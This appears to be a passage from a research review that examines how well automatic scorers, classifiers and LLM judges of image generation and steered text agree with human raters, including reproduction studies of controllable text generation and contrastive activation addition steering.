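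An audit also suggests that GenEval rejects many images that match their prompts. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) presents a steering method that turns a prompt into a list of requirements, then edits or regenerates the image until it passes them or runs out of attempts. GenEval rejected 227 of the method's images, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 classified 190 of these (84%) as meeting the prompt. In one case, GenEval failed to detect the toothbrush in a picture of a toothbrush below a pizza.

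The audit compares GenEval's judgments with GPT-5.5's, and no person checked the 227 images. GPT-5.5 was given only images that GenEval had rejected, so a lenient judge that accepted 84% of all images, good or bad, would have produced the same result. The audit is believable mainly because Kamath and colleagues found the same kind of error using human annotators.

### Agreement between current image judges and people

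Newer scorers usually use a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to check whether an image meets each requirement in the prompt. Kamath and colleagues built one called Soft-TIFA for a harder set of prompts with 3 to 10 requirements each. Its score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct answer for each requirement. In their test, a randomly chosen correct image would score higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one 94.5% of the time.

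Soft-TIFA is therefore good at distinguishing correct images from incorrect ones, but its average is not a success rate. People accepted 31.0% of Gemini's images, while Soft-TIFA's average was 44.6%, and the average was higher than the human rate for all eight generators. The geometric mean explains at least part of this. If an image clearly meets four requirements and the model gives a probability of only 0.1 to the fifth, people would probably count the image as a failure, but Soft-TIFA would score it (1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.1)^(1/5), or 0.63. With ten requirements and one such failure, the score would be 0.79. Soft-TIFA was much better at ranking the generators, with only 2 of the 28 pairs in a different order from the human ranking.

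Mun and colleagues report that their method raised this score, which they call prompt-level accuracy, from 34% to 71%. The gain is probably real, but it doesn't mean that 71% of the images met their prompts. The method also uses a vision-language model from the same family as the scorer. In a blind test on a different set of prompts, people judged that its images matched the prompt better than single-attempt ones 54% of the time, counting ties as half, and the difference was not statistically significant.

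Some 2026 studies compare image judges directly with human labels. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that say what an image must not show, such as "a non-red cup". Three people labeled each of 600 images, answering a separate question about each object and requirement. The table gives each scorer's kappa with the majority label. The last column, calculated from the published precision and recall, compares the number of images each scorer accepted with the number people accepted. For the language models, this column uses one question per requirement.

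| Scorer | One question for the whole prompt | One question per requirement | Same, with negative wording | Images accepted, relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 2% fewer |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 5% more |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 29% fewer |
| VQAScore | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 5% fewer |
| Detector pipeline | 0.72 | – | – | 7% more |

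The wording of the question affected agreement with people about as much as the choice of model did. Every judge agreed less with people when the question contained a negation, such as asking whether a bench is non-wooden instead of whether it is wooden. VQAScore got the total nearly right despite its low agreement on single images.

The detector pipeline works much like GenEval but with newer components, so updating the detector may be enough to keep this approach usable. Its kappa of 0.72 is slightly inflated because Elfatairy and colleagues set its thresholds using 140 of the 600 labeled images. The comparison with the human annotators' kappa of 0.66 also favors the pipeline, because the researchers scored each annotator against the other two but scored the pipeline against the majority of all three, which is a less noisy standard.

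Judging is harder when the prompt includes pictures. *TRACE-Bench* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) asked generators to combine elements from several reference images, for example by putting the pattern from a woman's dress on a coffee cup. Four judge models from Google and OpenAI answered yes-or-no checklists about 400 outputs and matched human annotators on 85% to 88% of the items. When the items were combined into a score for each skill, such as preserving a person's identity, the judges' scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.55 to 0.61. Averaging the four judges' scores raised the correlation to 0.66.

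The item agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most items pass. On the full benchmark, one of these judges gave the two generators average scores of 0.82 and 0.66, so a judge that answered every item favorably would probably match people about three-quarters of the time. If that estimate is right, the four judges' kappa is between 0.6 and 0.7, similar to the better scorers on negated prompts. *SANEval* (2026), a test of colors, shapes, textures, positions and numbers, also found only modest correlations when it compared its own scorer, GenEval and a third benchmark with human ratings of 500 images.

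The agreement figures for TRACE-Bench pool a strong proprietary generator, Nano Banana 2, with a weaker open one, Emu3.5, so they don't show whether the judges' error rates were the same on both.

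## What happens when published control scores are re-run

A second team can test a published control success rate without human raters by running the method again and scoring the new outputs. If the team keeps the original code, prompts and classifier, it learns whether the published number was accurate and how much it varies by chance. If it changes the prompts or the classifier, it learns how much the number depended on them. Neither re-run shows whether readers would find the target attribute in the text, because the new scores can contain the same classifier errors as the original ones.

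### The same code and the same classifiers

Lorandi and Belz (2024), in *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, re-ran Prior CTG and Multi CTG, two methods that steer GPT-2 with learned representations of attributes. They used the developers' code, classifier scripts and trained models, and generated five texts per target for each of 35 prompts.

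Most scores changed little when Lorandi and Belz re-ran them. For the stronger version of Prior CTG, the sentiment score went from 99.7% to 99.3% and the topic score from 97.8% to 98.2%. All 31 pairwise comparisons between systems came out in the same order. But these compared only versions of the developers' own methods, since Lorandi and Belz didn't re-run the rival methods.

The toxicity scores reproduced worst. The share of nontoxic outputs rose in all five comparisons, by 3.7 to 6.2 percentage points. The original paper names the Perspective API as the toxicity scorer, but the developers' script used a version of the language model DeBERTa. Lorandi and Belz tried both and kept DeBERTa, which came closer to the published scores. Because the share rose in every comparison, an undocumented difference in procedure seems a likelier explanation than chance. The original paper also left unclear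 what some averages and standard deviations covered.

Lorandi and Belz measured how close the re-run scores were to the published ones using a coefficient of variation, which for two scores is almost exactly their difference as a percentage of their mean. It averaged 1.2 for single targets and 1.4 for combined ones, while they report that repeated human evaluations rarely get below 5. Classifier scores are therefore easier to reproduce than human ratings, but that doesn't make them more accurate.

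### Twelve methods under the same conditions

In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, the same two researchers, Lorandi and Belz, changed the test conditions. They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of language technology papers, in September 2023 and found 110 papers that proposed a new model or control method. Of these, 44 controlled sentiment, topic or required keywords, but only ten came with code and trained models. They dropped two of the ten whose topics didn't match the others, then added two widely used methods from outside the archive and two prompted language models, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B, for a total of twelve systems.

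Each method continued the same 35 short openings from the PPLM experiments, 5,000 neutral openings from web pages, 1,571 story beginnings and 625 captions. Lorandi and Belz ran everything with three random seeds and weighted each dataset by its size in the overall scores, so the web openings account for 69% of each one.

The control score for each attribute was the average of three classifiers' scores. For sentiment, the classifiers were DistilBERT and T5, both trained on movie reviews from the SST-2 dataset, and DeBERTa, trained on Yelp reviews. For topic, they were DistilBERT, BERT and DeBERTa, all trained on the same news collection. No people rated the outputs, which the study lists as a limitation.

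The comparison was less even for topic than for sentiment. PPLM and CAT-PAW had an equivalent for only one of the four topics, science and technology, which was the easiest for every method. Their topic scores therefore aren't comparable with those of methods also tested on business and world news.

### Eight old scores and eight new ones

For six of the methods, Lorandi and Belz could compare their results with published scores on the same datasets.

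| Method and target | Original | Re-run | Known differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% | Two more classifiers |
| Prior CTG, topic | 97.8% | 89.7% | Two more classifiers |
| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% | Two more classifiers |
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% | Steering strength listed as zero |
| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% | Other classifiers, 35 prompts instead of 15 |
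| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% | Other classifiers, 35 prompts instead of 15 |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% | Other prompts, targets and way of averaging |
| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1% | 76.5% | Original measured keyword frequency |

Five of the eight scores fell. The correlation between old and new scores was 0.31, which is not statistically significant. The study concludes that published claims may substantially misrepresent what these systems can do. With only eight pairs, however, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be significant. The result also depends heavily on one doubtful pair, DExperts, without which the correlation is 0.74.

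The DExperts score fell by 45 points, almost certainly because of a fault in the re-run. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, steered GPT-2 with two smaller or equally large models, an "expert" trained on positive reviews and an "anti-expert" trained on negative ones. The probability of the next word x becomes:

p̃(x) ∝ p(x) · [p⁺(x) / p⁻(x)]^α

Here p is GPT-2's probability, p⁺ is the expert's, p⁻ is the anti-expert's, and α sets the strength. The original experiments set α to 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text, and the instructions published with the *DExperts* code also use 3.2. The appendix of the comparative study lists α as 0.0. Any ratio raised to the power zero is 1, so at that setting the expert and anti-expert have no effect, and the method produces ordinary GPT-2 text.

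The scores fit this explanation. If it is correct, the average over both targets should be about 50% with any classifier, as with unsteered text in the PPLM experiments. The three classifiers gave DExperts averages of 50.5%, 50.3% and 50.4%. In the original paper, unsteered GPT-2 wrote positive text 50.0% of the time on the neutral web openings.

A change of classifier can't explain the fall. The original score came from Hugging Face's standard sentiment tool, which *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) identifies as DistilBERT trained on SST-2. The re-run used this classifier along with two others. In *Air-Decoding* (2023), Zhong, Wang and colleagues also ran DExperts from its public code and got 94.7% with a different classifier. Lorandi and Belz note that the difference for DExperts is especially large but don't discuss the zero in their appendix.

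Multi CTG has a similar problem, although it isn't among the eight comparisons. When asked for one of two sentiments and one of four topics, it matched the sentiment 50.1% of the time, the topic 24.9% and both 12.5%. Those are the rates expected if the model never received the target. Lorandi and Belz's 2024 re-run of the same method had obtained 84.9% for sentiment and 84.5% for topic, and the later study doesn't explain the difference.

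The rises for CAT-PAW mean little either. *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) introduced CAT-PAW as an add-on that adjusts the steering strength at each word, and tested it on four existing methods. The 52.1% is the average probability of positive sentiment that a classifier gave to texts from one of these combinations, over a range of strengths that began at zero. Each text had to turn positive after one of two openings, "My dog died" or "The food is awful". The re-run used more varied openings, asked for both positive and negative sentiment, and counted accepted outputs.

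The 49.1% listed as the original topic score may be a copying error, because it also appears in that paper's sentiment results as the average for a different combination. Even if it is correct, it isn't comparable with a classifier's success rate, because Gu and colleagues measured topic control by the frequency of topic keywords.

PPLM's 3.4-point rise could be due to chance. The 35 openings, two targets and three seeds give 210 texts, so the margin of error is at least five points.

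*BOLT* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) describes a method that adjusts a language model's word scores until the output satisfies a sentiment classifier and a fluency measure. In the original tests, the guiding classifier accepted 95.8% of outputs, an external classifier accepted 80.1%, and human raters found the intended sentiment in 56.7%. When the method was re-run with new classifiers, the external score fell 15 points to 64.9%, which is closer to the human figure. This doesn't establish that the new classifiers are more accurate, because the outputs and prompts also differed.

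Prior CTG's fall is harder to explain. In 2024, Lorandi and Belz had reproduced its sentiment score almost exactly, using the developers' own scripts and the same 35 openings. The later study used the DeBERTa classifier from those scripts, along with two others. Over all four datasets, the DeBERTa classifier scored Prior CTG at 92.3% and the other two gave 92.8%, so the extra classifiers probably didn't cause the drop. A difference in the generation settings seems more likely.

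### GeDi and the choice of classifier

The comparison of old and new scores mixes several changes at once. Scoring the same outputs with three classifiers isolates one of them. These are the sentiment results for the three best methods, over all four datasets:

| Scorer | GeDi | DisCup | Prior CTG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 95.0% | 92.9% | 92.8% |
| T5 | 97.6% | 92.5% | 92.8% |
| DeBERTa | 81.0% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
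| Average of the three | 91.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Majority vote on each text | 97.4% | 92.9% | 92.4% |

Of the three methods, GeDi ranks last by the average and first by majority vote, while Prior CTG's rankings are the reverse. A researcher who used only one classifier could have reported a success rate for GeDi anywhere from 81% to 98%, depending on which one they chose.

DeBERTa probably gave GeDi a low score because it labels too few texts as positive. On a test set of Yelp reviews, DeBERTa identified only 73% of the positive ones, though nearly all the reviews it labeled positive were correct. GeDi's scores were almost perfect for negative targets but lower and more variable for positive ones, where such a classifier's labels would differ from those of the others.

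However, the error rates on Yelp can't be used to correct these scores. DeBERTa was 85.7% accurate on the reviews. If its error rates were the same on generated text, a perfect method would score 85.7% with equal numbers of positive and negative targets. Prior CTG scored 92.3%, so DeBERTa must make errors less often on Prior CTG's text than on the reviews. Nobody has measured its error rates on either method's text.

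Agreement between two of the three classifiers doesn't establish which score is right. DistilBERT and T5 were trained on the same movie reviews and may make the same mistakes. The DeBERTa classifier comes from Prior CTG's developers, who may have consulted its scores when making design choices. Averaging the three scores reduces the influence of any one classifier, but it can't show which of them matches readers' judgments.

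### Two targets at once

Some methods steer toward two targets at once, such as negative sentiment and the topic of sports. Researchers usually score each target separately and report the average, which can be much higher than the share of outputs that meet both. If a method always gets the sentiment right but gets the topic right only half the time, its average is 75%, but only 50% of its outputs meet both targets.

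The comparative study reports both figures, using a majority vote of the three classifiers for each attribute:

| Method | Sentiment | Topic | Average | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 85.5% | 64.9% | 75.2% | 53.9% |
| PPLM | 59.7% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 51.9% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples in the prompt | 87.6% | 55.7% | 71.6% | 48.4% |
| Multi CTG | 50.1% | 24.9% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

For success rates s and t on the two targets, the joint rate must lie within these limits:

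s + t − 1 ≤ joint rate ≤ the smaller of s and t

For Prior CTG, the joint rate must fall between 50.4% and 64.9%, so even its maximum is ten points below the average. If success on the two targets were independent, the joint rate would be s × t, or 55.5%, close to the observed 53.9%. The same product gives 51.7% for PPLM and 48.8% for Llama 2, both within half a point of the observed rates.

The gap between the average score and the share of outputs that meet every target grows with more targets. In the 2024 re-run, the best version of Prior CTG scored 91.8% for sentiment, 89.3% for topic and 98.6% for nontoxicity, an average of 93.2%. If the three were independent, about 81% of its outputs would meet all three targets. Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from 80% to 89%.

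The comparative study describes PPLM as the best method by both the average and the joint rate, but its own results put Prior CTG ahead on both. PPLM's topic score is also probably inflated, because PPLM had no equivalent for three of the four topics.

### A re-run with human raters

Zhong and colleagues re-ran older methods as baselines for their own and scored the results with both a classifier and human raters. Three people rated each sampled text from 1 to 5 for how well it achieved the target attribute. The classifier ranked the eight sentiment systems in the same order as the human raters did, and the two rankings of the five topic systems also matched.

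That strongly supports ranking methods by classifier, although two of the eight systems are different sizes of the team's own method, and some systems with similar classifier scores had very different human ratings. GeDi, DExperts and DisCup scored 94.2%, 94.7% and 95.2% on the classifier, which many researchers would treat as a tie, but their human ratings were 3.38, 3.51 and 3.85. The gap between GeDi's and DisCup's human ratings is more than a quarter of the range across all eight systems, which runs from 2.28 to 4.03.

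## Language-model judges of steered text, checked against people

Human ratings like those that separated GeDi, DExperts and DisCup are expensive, and a classifier needs labeled training texts for every new attribute. An LLM judge needs only a written description of the attribute. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) observe in *MetaSteer* that steering research now typically relies on a single leading model as the judge, although researchers have done little to establish how reliable such judges are on steered text.

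### Three ratings and a total

In AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, a model answers ordinary instructions while a steering method pushes it to include an unrelated concept. GPT-4o-mini then rates each answer from 0 to 2 on three qualities, using a separate prompt for each quality. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this scheme to compare 23 steering methods and includes its prompts.

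For the concept rating, the judge receives the concept and the answer but not the instruction. It writes a short explanation, then gives 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is somewhat present and 2 if it is clearly present, ignoring grammar and coherence. For the instruction rating, the judge rates only whether the answer is on the instruction's topic, so bad advice on the right topic can still score 2. For the fluency rating, it receives only the answer.

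The total is the harmonic mean of the concept rating C, the instruction rating I and the fluency rating F:

total = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is 0, the total is 0. An answer that repeats the concept's name fifty times might score 2 for concept and still get a total of 0 because its fluency is rated 0. With three whole-number ratings, the only possible totals are 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2, so a one-point disagreement on one rating can change the total a lot. If an answer is rated 2 for both concept and instruction, lowering its fluency rating from 1 to 0 reduces the total from 1.5 to 0.

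A method's total also depends on when the ratings are averaged. Suppose half of its answers express the concept but ignore the instruction (2, 0, 2), and the other half do the reverse (0, 2, 2). Every answer has a total of 0. If researchers average each rating first, they get 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. Yang and colleagues calculate the total for each answer, as AxBench does. The totals in *MetaSteer* are consistent with averaging the ratings first. For prompted answers from Gemma-2-9B, for example, the average ratings are 1.03, 1.80 and 1.12, and their harmonic mean is the published 1.24. Averaging first can raise a total but never lower it, so these figures aren't comparable with AxBench's.

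An example from Jafari and colleagues shows how small disagreements between the judge and a human rater add up. The instruction asked which drawers to have for clothes, and the concept was scientific terms about research findings. One answer came from a prompted model and the other from a model tuned with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The judge gave the prompted answer 1 on all three ratings and the DPO answer 2 on all three, for overall scores of 1.0 and 2.0. The human rater gave the prompted answer one point more for fluency and the DPO answer one point less for relevance to the instruction. These changes bring the overall scores to 1.2 and 1.5, reducing the DPO answer's lead from 1.0 to 0.3.

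### AxBench's check on its judge

Wu and colleagues had five people each rate 30 steered outputs from six methods applied to Gemma-2-9B. Yang and colleagues report that the average correlation was 0.57 between people's ratings and 0.58 between the language-model judge's ratings and people's. They take this as support for using the judge in their own study.

In this comparison, the judge is about as good as one more human rater, but well short of perfect. If each person's rating combines an impression shared by all readers with independent noise of the same size, a correlation of 0.57 between two people means that the shared impression accounts for 57% of the variance in their ratings. A judge that captured this impression perfectly would correlate with each person at √0.57, or about 0.75. The actual judge reached 0.58, which implies a correlation of about 0.77 with the shared impression,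 compared with 0.75 for one person's ratings and about 0.93 for the average of five people's ratings.

The sample was also small. If all five people rated the same 30 outputs, a correlation of 0.58 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.78, so the judge could be much worse than a person or somewhat better.

Later studies have relied heavily on this check. Yang and colleagues scored 23 methods on up to 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma without collecting new human ratings. Most of those methods can't have been among the original six, and the study's concept prompt is worded differently from the AxBench paper's. Yang and colleagues did use a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to write the training examples and steering prompts, which reduces the risk that the judge favors its own text.

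### Newer validations

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger check. They steered three small models toward 150 concepts at many strengths, producing 1.4 million outputs. GPT-5-nano labeled each output under-steered if the concept was missing, successful if the answer was coherent and included the concept, and over-steered if the answer had broken down. Three people labeled 600 randomly chosen outputs, 100 for each combination of model and steering method.

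*Chain of Risk* (2026), which proposes a steering method to make reasoning models safer, validated its judges' ratings of how severely a model's reasoning or final answer violated safety principles. The last three rows of the table come from studies of other kinds of text. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests AI replies against a rubric of undesirable behavior, *Framing the Narrative* (2026) rates political slant, and *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) rates whether two database entries describe the same thing.

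| Study | What people and judge rated | Items | People | Judge with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Concept, instruction, fluency | 30 per person | 5 | r = 0.58 | r = 0.57 |
| Jafari and colleagues | AxBench ratings; steering and coherence of free text | 50 | 1 | ICC ≈ 0.70 | – |
| Fan and colleagues | Under-steered, successful or over-steered | 600 | 3 | κ = 0.83 | – |
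| *Chain of Risk*, reasoning | Severity of safety failures | 80, with answers | 3 | r = 0.80 | r = 0.74 |
| *Chain of Risk*, answers | Severity of safety failures | 80, with reasoning | 3 | r = 0.82 | r = 0.78 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Rubric violations, yes or no | 90 | 6 | κ = 0.71 | within 0.05 of the judge's |
| *Framing the Narrative* | Political slant | 200 | 3 | r = 0.85 | r = 0.77 |
| *Entity Alignment* | Whether two entries match | 102 | 2 | ρ = 0.86 to 0.92 | ρ = 0.97 |

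The ICC, or intraclass correlation, measures how consistently raters score the same items. The different statistics aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that judges do best when the answer is clear from the text. Many of Fan and colleagues' concepts are like this, such as replying in uppercase, using emojis or opening with a greeting. They rejected AxBench's list because many of its concepts are very specific. One is "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems", and two careful readers could easily disagree about whether an answer on wardrobes includes any.

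People also agree with one another less on vague attributes, where judges seem to match them. In the AxBench and *Chain of Risk* checks, people agreed moderately with one another, and the judge agreed with them equally well or slightly better. On matching database entries, where people agreed almost perfectly, all three judges fell short of that level. A judge can therefore equal human raters because the raters are inconsistent. Elangovan and colleagues found much the same when they separated the sentence pairs that everyone had labeled alike. People can still rate generated text consistently. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 model responses with an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs of raters, so inconsistent human ratings can't explain large gaps between a judge and those people.

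Judges that seem to agree with people better than people agree with each other may not do so. *Framing the Narrative* reports a correlation of 0.85 between the median rating of three people and the median rating of three judges, and an average correlation of 0.77 between individual people. These figures aren't directly comparable, because combining several ratings removes noise and raises the correlation. If medians behave like averages and both groups shared the same underlying impression, the medians of three people who correlate at 0.77 and three judges who correlate at 0.79 could correlate at about 0.91. The observed 0.85 is good, but it is below this more appropriate benchmark.

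### A kappa of 0.83 and the success rate

Fan and colleagues' kappa is the best result on steered text, and they drew their sample at random. But the kappa measures agreement across three labels, while a control success rate depends on only one. Steering succeeded in about 18% of their outputs on average, so probably only around 110 of the 600 sampled outputs were successes. It is easy to tell a normal answer that lacks the concept from a stream of repeated emojis, and such easy distinctions raise the kappa.

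Suppose people label 250 outputs as under-steered, 110 as successful and 240 as over-steered. The judge labels 30 of the successes as under-steered and 30 of the under-steered outputs as successes, and gets everything else right. It agrees with people on 90% of the outputs, with a kappa of 0.84, but it misses 27% of the successes, and 27% of the outputs it calls successful are failures. The success rate calculated from its labels still matches the rate from people's labels, because the two kinds of error cancel. On a method that succeeds more often, the same error rates would produce an undercount.

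A short program could have checked many of the concepts without a language-model judge, including replies with exactly three bullet points, replies in exactly two sentences and replies that use the word "key" at least twice. Steering toward surface features like these succeeded in 7% to 15% of outputs, compared with 13% to 30% for features of discourse such as tone or jokes. Fan and colleagues suggest that steering vectors capture surface features less well. That may be right, but language models can also miscount sentences and bullet points, and using a program would have ruled out such errors for many of the concepts.

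### One rater, or a chosen sample

Jafari and colleagues' check used one rater, a postgraduate student who speaks English as a second language. With 50 outputs, an intraclass correlation of 0.70 has a confidence interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.82. The version of the intraclass correlation they used, like an ordinary correlation, ignores any constant difference between the two sets of scores.

The choice of rater can matter as much as the sample size. In *EUDAIMONIA*, two people labeled the same 30 replies, and the judge's kappa was 0.77 with one and 0.43 with the other. The judge agreed with the first person on 27 replies and with the second on 23, a difference of only four. Across all six raters, kappa ranged from 0.43 to 0.86, so the judge could have seemed mediocre or excellent if only one of them had been used.

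Some researchers validate a judge by showing people its labels and asking whether they agree, which saves time but encourages them to defer to the judge. If a rater would disagree with the judge on 20 of 100 outputs without seeing its labels, but rejects only 10 of those 20 labels after seeing them, measured agreement rises from 80% to 90%. The effect is probably largest on ambiguous outputs, where the validation is meant to measure independent judgment.

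Researchers may also choose the sample by the judge's verdicts, such as 50 outputs it accepted and 50 it rejected. This guarantees enough rejected outputs to study, but it distorts the estimated error rates. Suppose a steering method succeeds on 900 of 1,000 outputs, and the judge accepts 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. The judge then accepts 820 outputs, of which 810 are real successes, and rejects 180, of which only 90 are real failures. In the balanced sample, people would agree with about 49 of the 50 acceptances but only 25 of the 50 rejections. Agreement would be 74%, although the judge is right on 90% of all outputs, and its true positive rate would appear to be 66% instead of 90%.

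Researchers can correct this by weighting each group by its real share of the outputs. Here, that is 0.82 × 98.8% + 0.18 × 50%, which is 90% again. Without the weights, a success rate corrected with the sample's error rates would be badly off.

Balancing a sample can also make a judge look better, because a mixture of severe and harmless cases makes a high correlation easier to reach. *Chain of Risk* used 80 samples balanced across types of failure, and the correlation would probably be lower on a model whose answers were nearly all safe.

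Matching database entries shows how strong this effect can be. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, the judges' correlations with people were at least 0.86 over all 102 pairs. Among the 50 or so pairs that matched, the correlations were between 0.23 and 0.41 when the prompt labeled the pairs as matches. The label may have anchored the judges' scores. But people had given all of those pairs high scores, so there was little variation to correlate with. The paper treats either explanation as possible.

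### Judges compared with one another

Jafari and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 score the same AxBench outputs from Gemma-2-2B. The table shows how closely the three judges agreed on each steering method, measured by Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation. LoRA and LoReFT train small additions to the model. LAT, difference of means and PCA each calculate a steering vector.

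| Steering method | ICC | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| LoReFT | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Prompting | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| LAT | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| PCA | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| DPO | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| All outputs together | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The pooled alpha is higher than the alpha for every individual method except LoRA. Pooling adds easy comparisons, such as those between a method that nearly always fails and one that usually succeeds, and judges agree on those. They agree less about which of a single method's outputs worked, and a developer needs this agreement to choose a steering strength or find the failures.

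For prompting and DPO, alpha is much lower than the intraclass correlation. Alpha counts differences in overall level as disagreement, while this version of the intraclass correlation doesn't, so the judges agreed more on the order of these outputs than on their scores. Jafari and colleagues saw the same pattern in the score distributions, where one judge was consistently more lenient, particularly on these two methods. Leniency that varies by method can distort comparisons, because switching to a more lenient judge would raise some methods' scores more than others'. In this study the ranking of the methods was stable across all three judges, which is reassuring as long as the judges don't share the same errors.

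Jafari and colleagues suggest that the judges disagreed most about DPO because its outputs express concepts more subtly. Alpha could also be low because the outputs vary little, as with the matching database entries. Either way, DPO is the method in the table most like MetaSteer, which has the same training objective, so the judges agree least about the kind of text on which the paper's main claims depend.

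Fan and colleagues also compared GPT-5-nano's labels with those of GPT-5.5, a much more capable model, and got a kappa of 0.74, lower than the 0.83 between GPT-5-nano and people. With the mix of labels in the earlier example, a kappa of 0.74 means the two models disagreed on about one output in six. Replacing the judge would therefore change many labels, even though human annotators had largely agreed with GPT-5-nano's. The comparison doesn't show which model was wrong more often.

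The wording of the judge's prompt can matter just as much, as it did for Elfatairy and colleagues' image judges and for the small Llama model that Mukherjee and colleagues tested. Prompts for judging steered text also define success differently. AxBench's concept prompt tells the judge to ignore coherence and never mentions steering. Fan and colleagues' prompt tells the judge that the answer comes from a steered model and asks whether the steering "feels natural". A fluent answer that forces in an irrelevant remark about research methods could get full marks for concept under the first prompt and still not count as a success under the second. Validating one prompt against people's judgments therefore doesn't validate the other, or the reworded concept prompt that Yang and colleagues used.

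### When matching people is good enough

The usual defense of these judges is that people are the standard, so a judge that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other can replace a human rater. For estimating an average, this is reasonable if the judge's errors are independent across outputs. A judge that correlates with people at only 0.58 makes many errors on single outputs, but random errors mostly cancel over thousands of outputs. AxBench has about 32,000 test examples in Jafari and colleagues' setup. If the judge's total score for one output has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over all 32,000 has a standard error of about 0.003.

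Averaging over many outputs does not remove an error that affects all of them. Five human raters have different biases, which partly cancel when researchers average their ratings, but a single language-model judge applies the same biases to all 32,000 outputs. If it always rates stiff but correct prose as awkward, the average is off by the full amount of that mistake, however many outputs it scores. A correlation with human ratings can't reveal this error, and a kappa pooled over several methods can hide an error that affects only one of them.

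A bias like this can change a ranking if it affects some methods' text more than others'. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, MetaSteer's total was 1.59 and prompting's was 1.53. GPT-4o-mini rated the prompted text 1.40 for fluency on average, which is fairly low for an unmodified model. In the example about drawers, the human rater found the prompted answer more fluent than the judge did. If readers rated the prompted text 0.2 higher for fluency and agreed with the judge on everything else, prompting would lead with a total of 1.61. One example is no evidence that the judge has this bias, but the published lead is so narrow that a modest bias would reverse it, and a check on 50 outputs could not detect a bias that small.

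To detect whether a judge favors one method, researchers need people to rate outputs from each method separately, then compare the average human and judge scores for each. If the human and judge scores for an output typically differ by about half a point, ruling out a bias of 0.06 points toward one method takes roughly 530 human-rated outputs per method. Ruling out a bias of 0.3 points takes about 20 per method.

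## Multiple-choice steering scores against open-ended behavior

A multiple-choice test of steering needs no judge. The researcher gives the model a question with two listed answers, one of which shows the target behavior, and records the probability the model assigns to each answer's letter. Steering counts as successful if it raises the average probability of the target letter. This score is exact and easy to compute, but people mostly use models to generate text. To find out whether the score predicts the model's behavior in that text, researchers have to ask the steered model similar questions without listed answers.

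### Contrastive activation addition

Most of the evidence concerns contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. It makes a steering vector from the usual difference in average activations, but takes the activations from answers to multiple-choice questions:

1. Collect questions with two answers, (A) and (B), one showing the behavior and the other its opposite. For example, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. "Yes" shows corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct or change it.
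2. Write out each question twice, ending once with the letter of the target answer and once with the other letter.
3. Run the model on both versions and average the difference between its activations h at the position of the letter over all N questions:

v = (1/N) Σ [h(question, target letter) − h(question, other letter)]

During generation, CAA adds v, times a chosen multiplier, at every position after the user's prompt.

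On Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector with a multiplier of 1 raised the average probability of the target answer on 50 new questions for six of the seven behaviors. The average rose from 0.57 to 0.83 for corrigibility and from 0.78 to 0.86 for refusal, but fell from 0.63 to 0.60 for sycophancy.

### How a letter gets into the vector

The two versions of a question differ only in their last letter, so the difference in activations reflects the letter as well as the behavior. Panickssery and colleagues found that they could always separate the activations by letter, but by behavior only from about a third of the way through the model's layers.

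Suppose the difference for one question is b + l when the target answer is A and b − l when it is B, where b comes from the behavior and l from the letter. If the target is A in a share f of the questions, the average is:

v = b + (2f − 1)l

The letter component cancels out of the steering vector if the target answer is A in half of the questions and B in the other half. If the target is A in 70% of them, 40% of the letter component remains, and the vector pushes the model toward A regardless of which behavior A describes. A test with the same imbalance would count some of that push as successful steering.

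Balancing the letters doesn't remove every letter effect. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) made CAA vectors from 40 datasets with randomized answer letters. Many vectors still worked better when the target answer had a particular letter, such as B for one corrigibility dataset and A for one self-awareness dataset. In several datasets, steering pushed the model away from the target answer on almost half of the questions, which an average score can hide.

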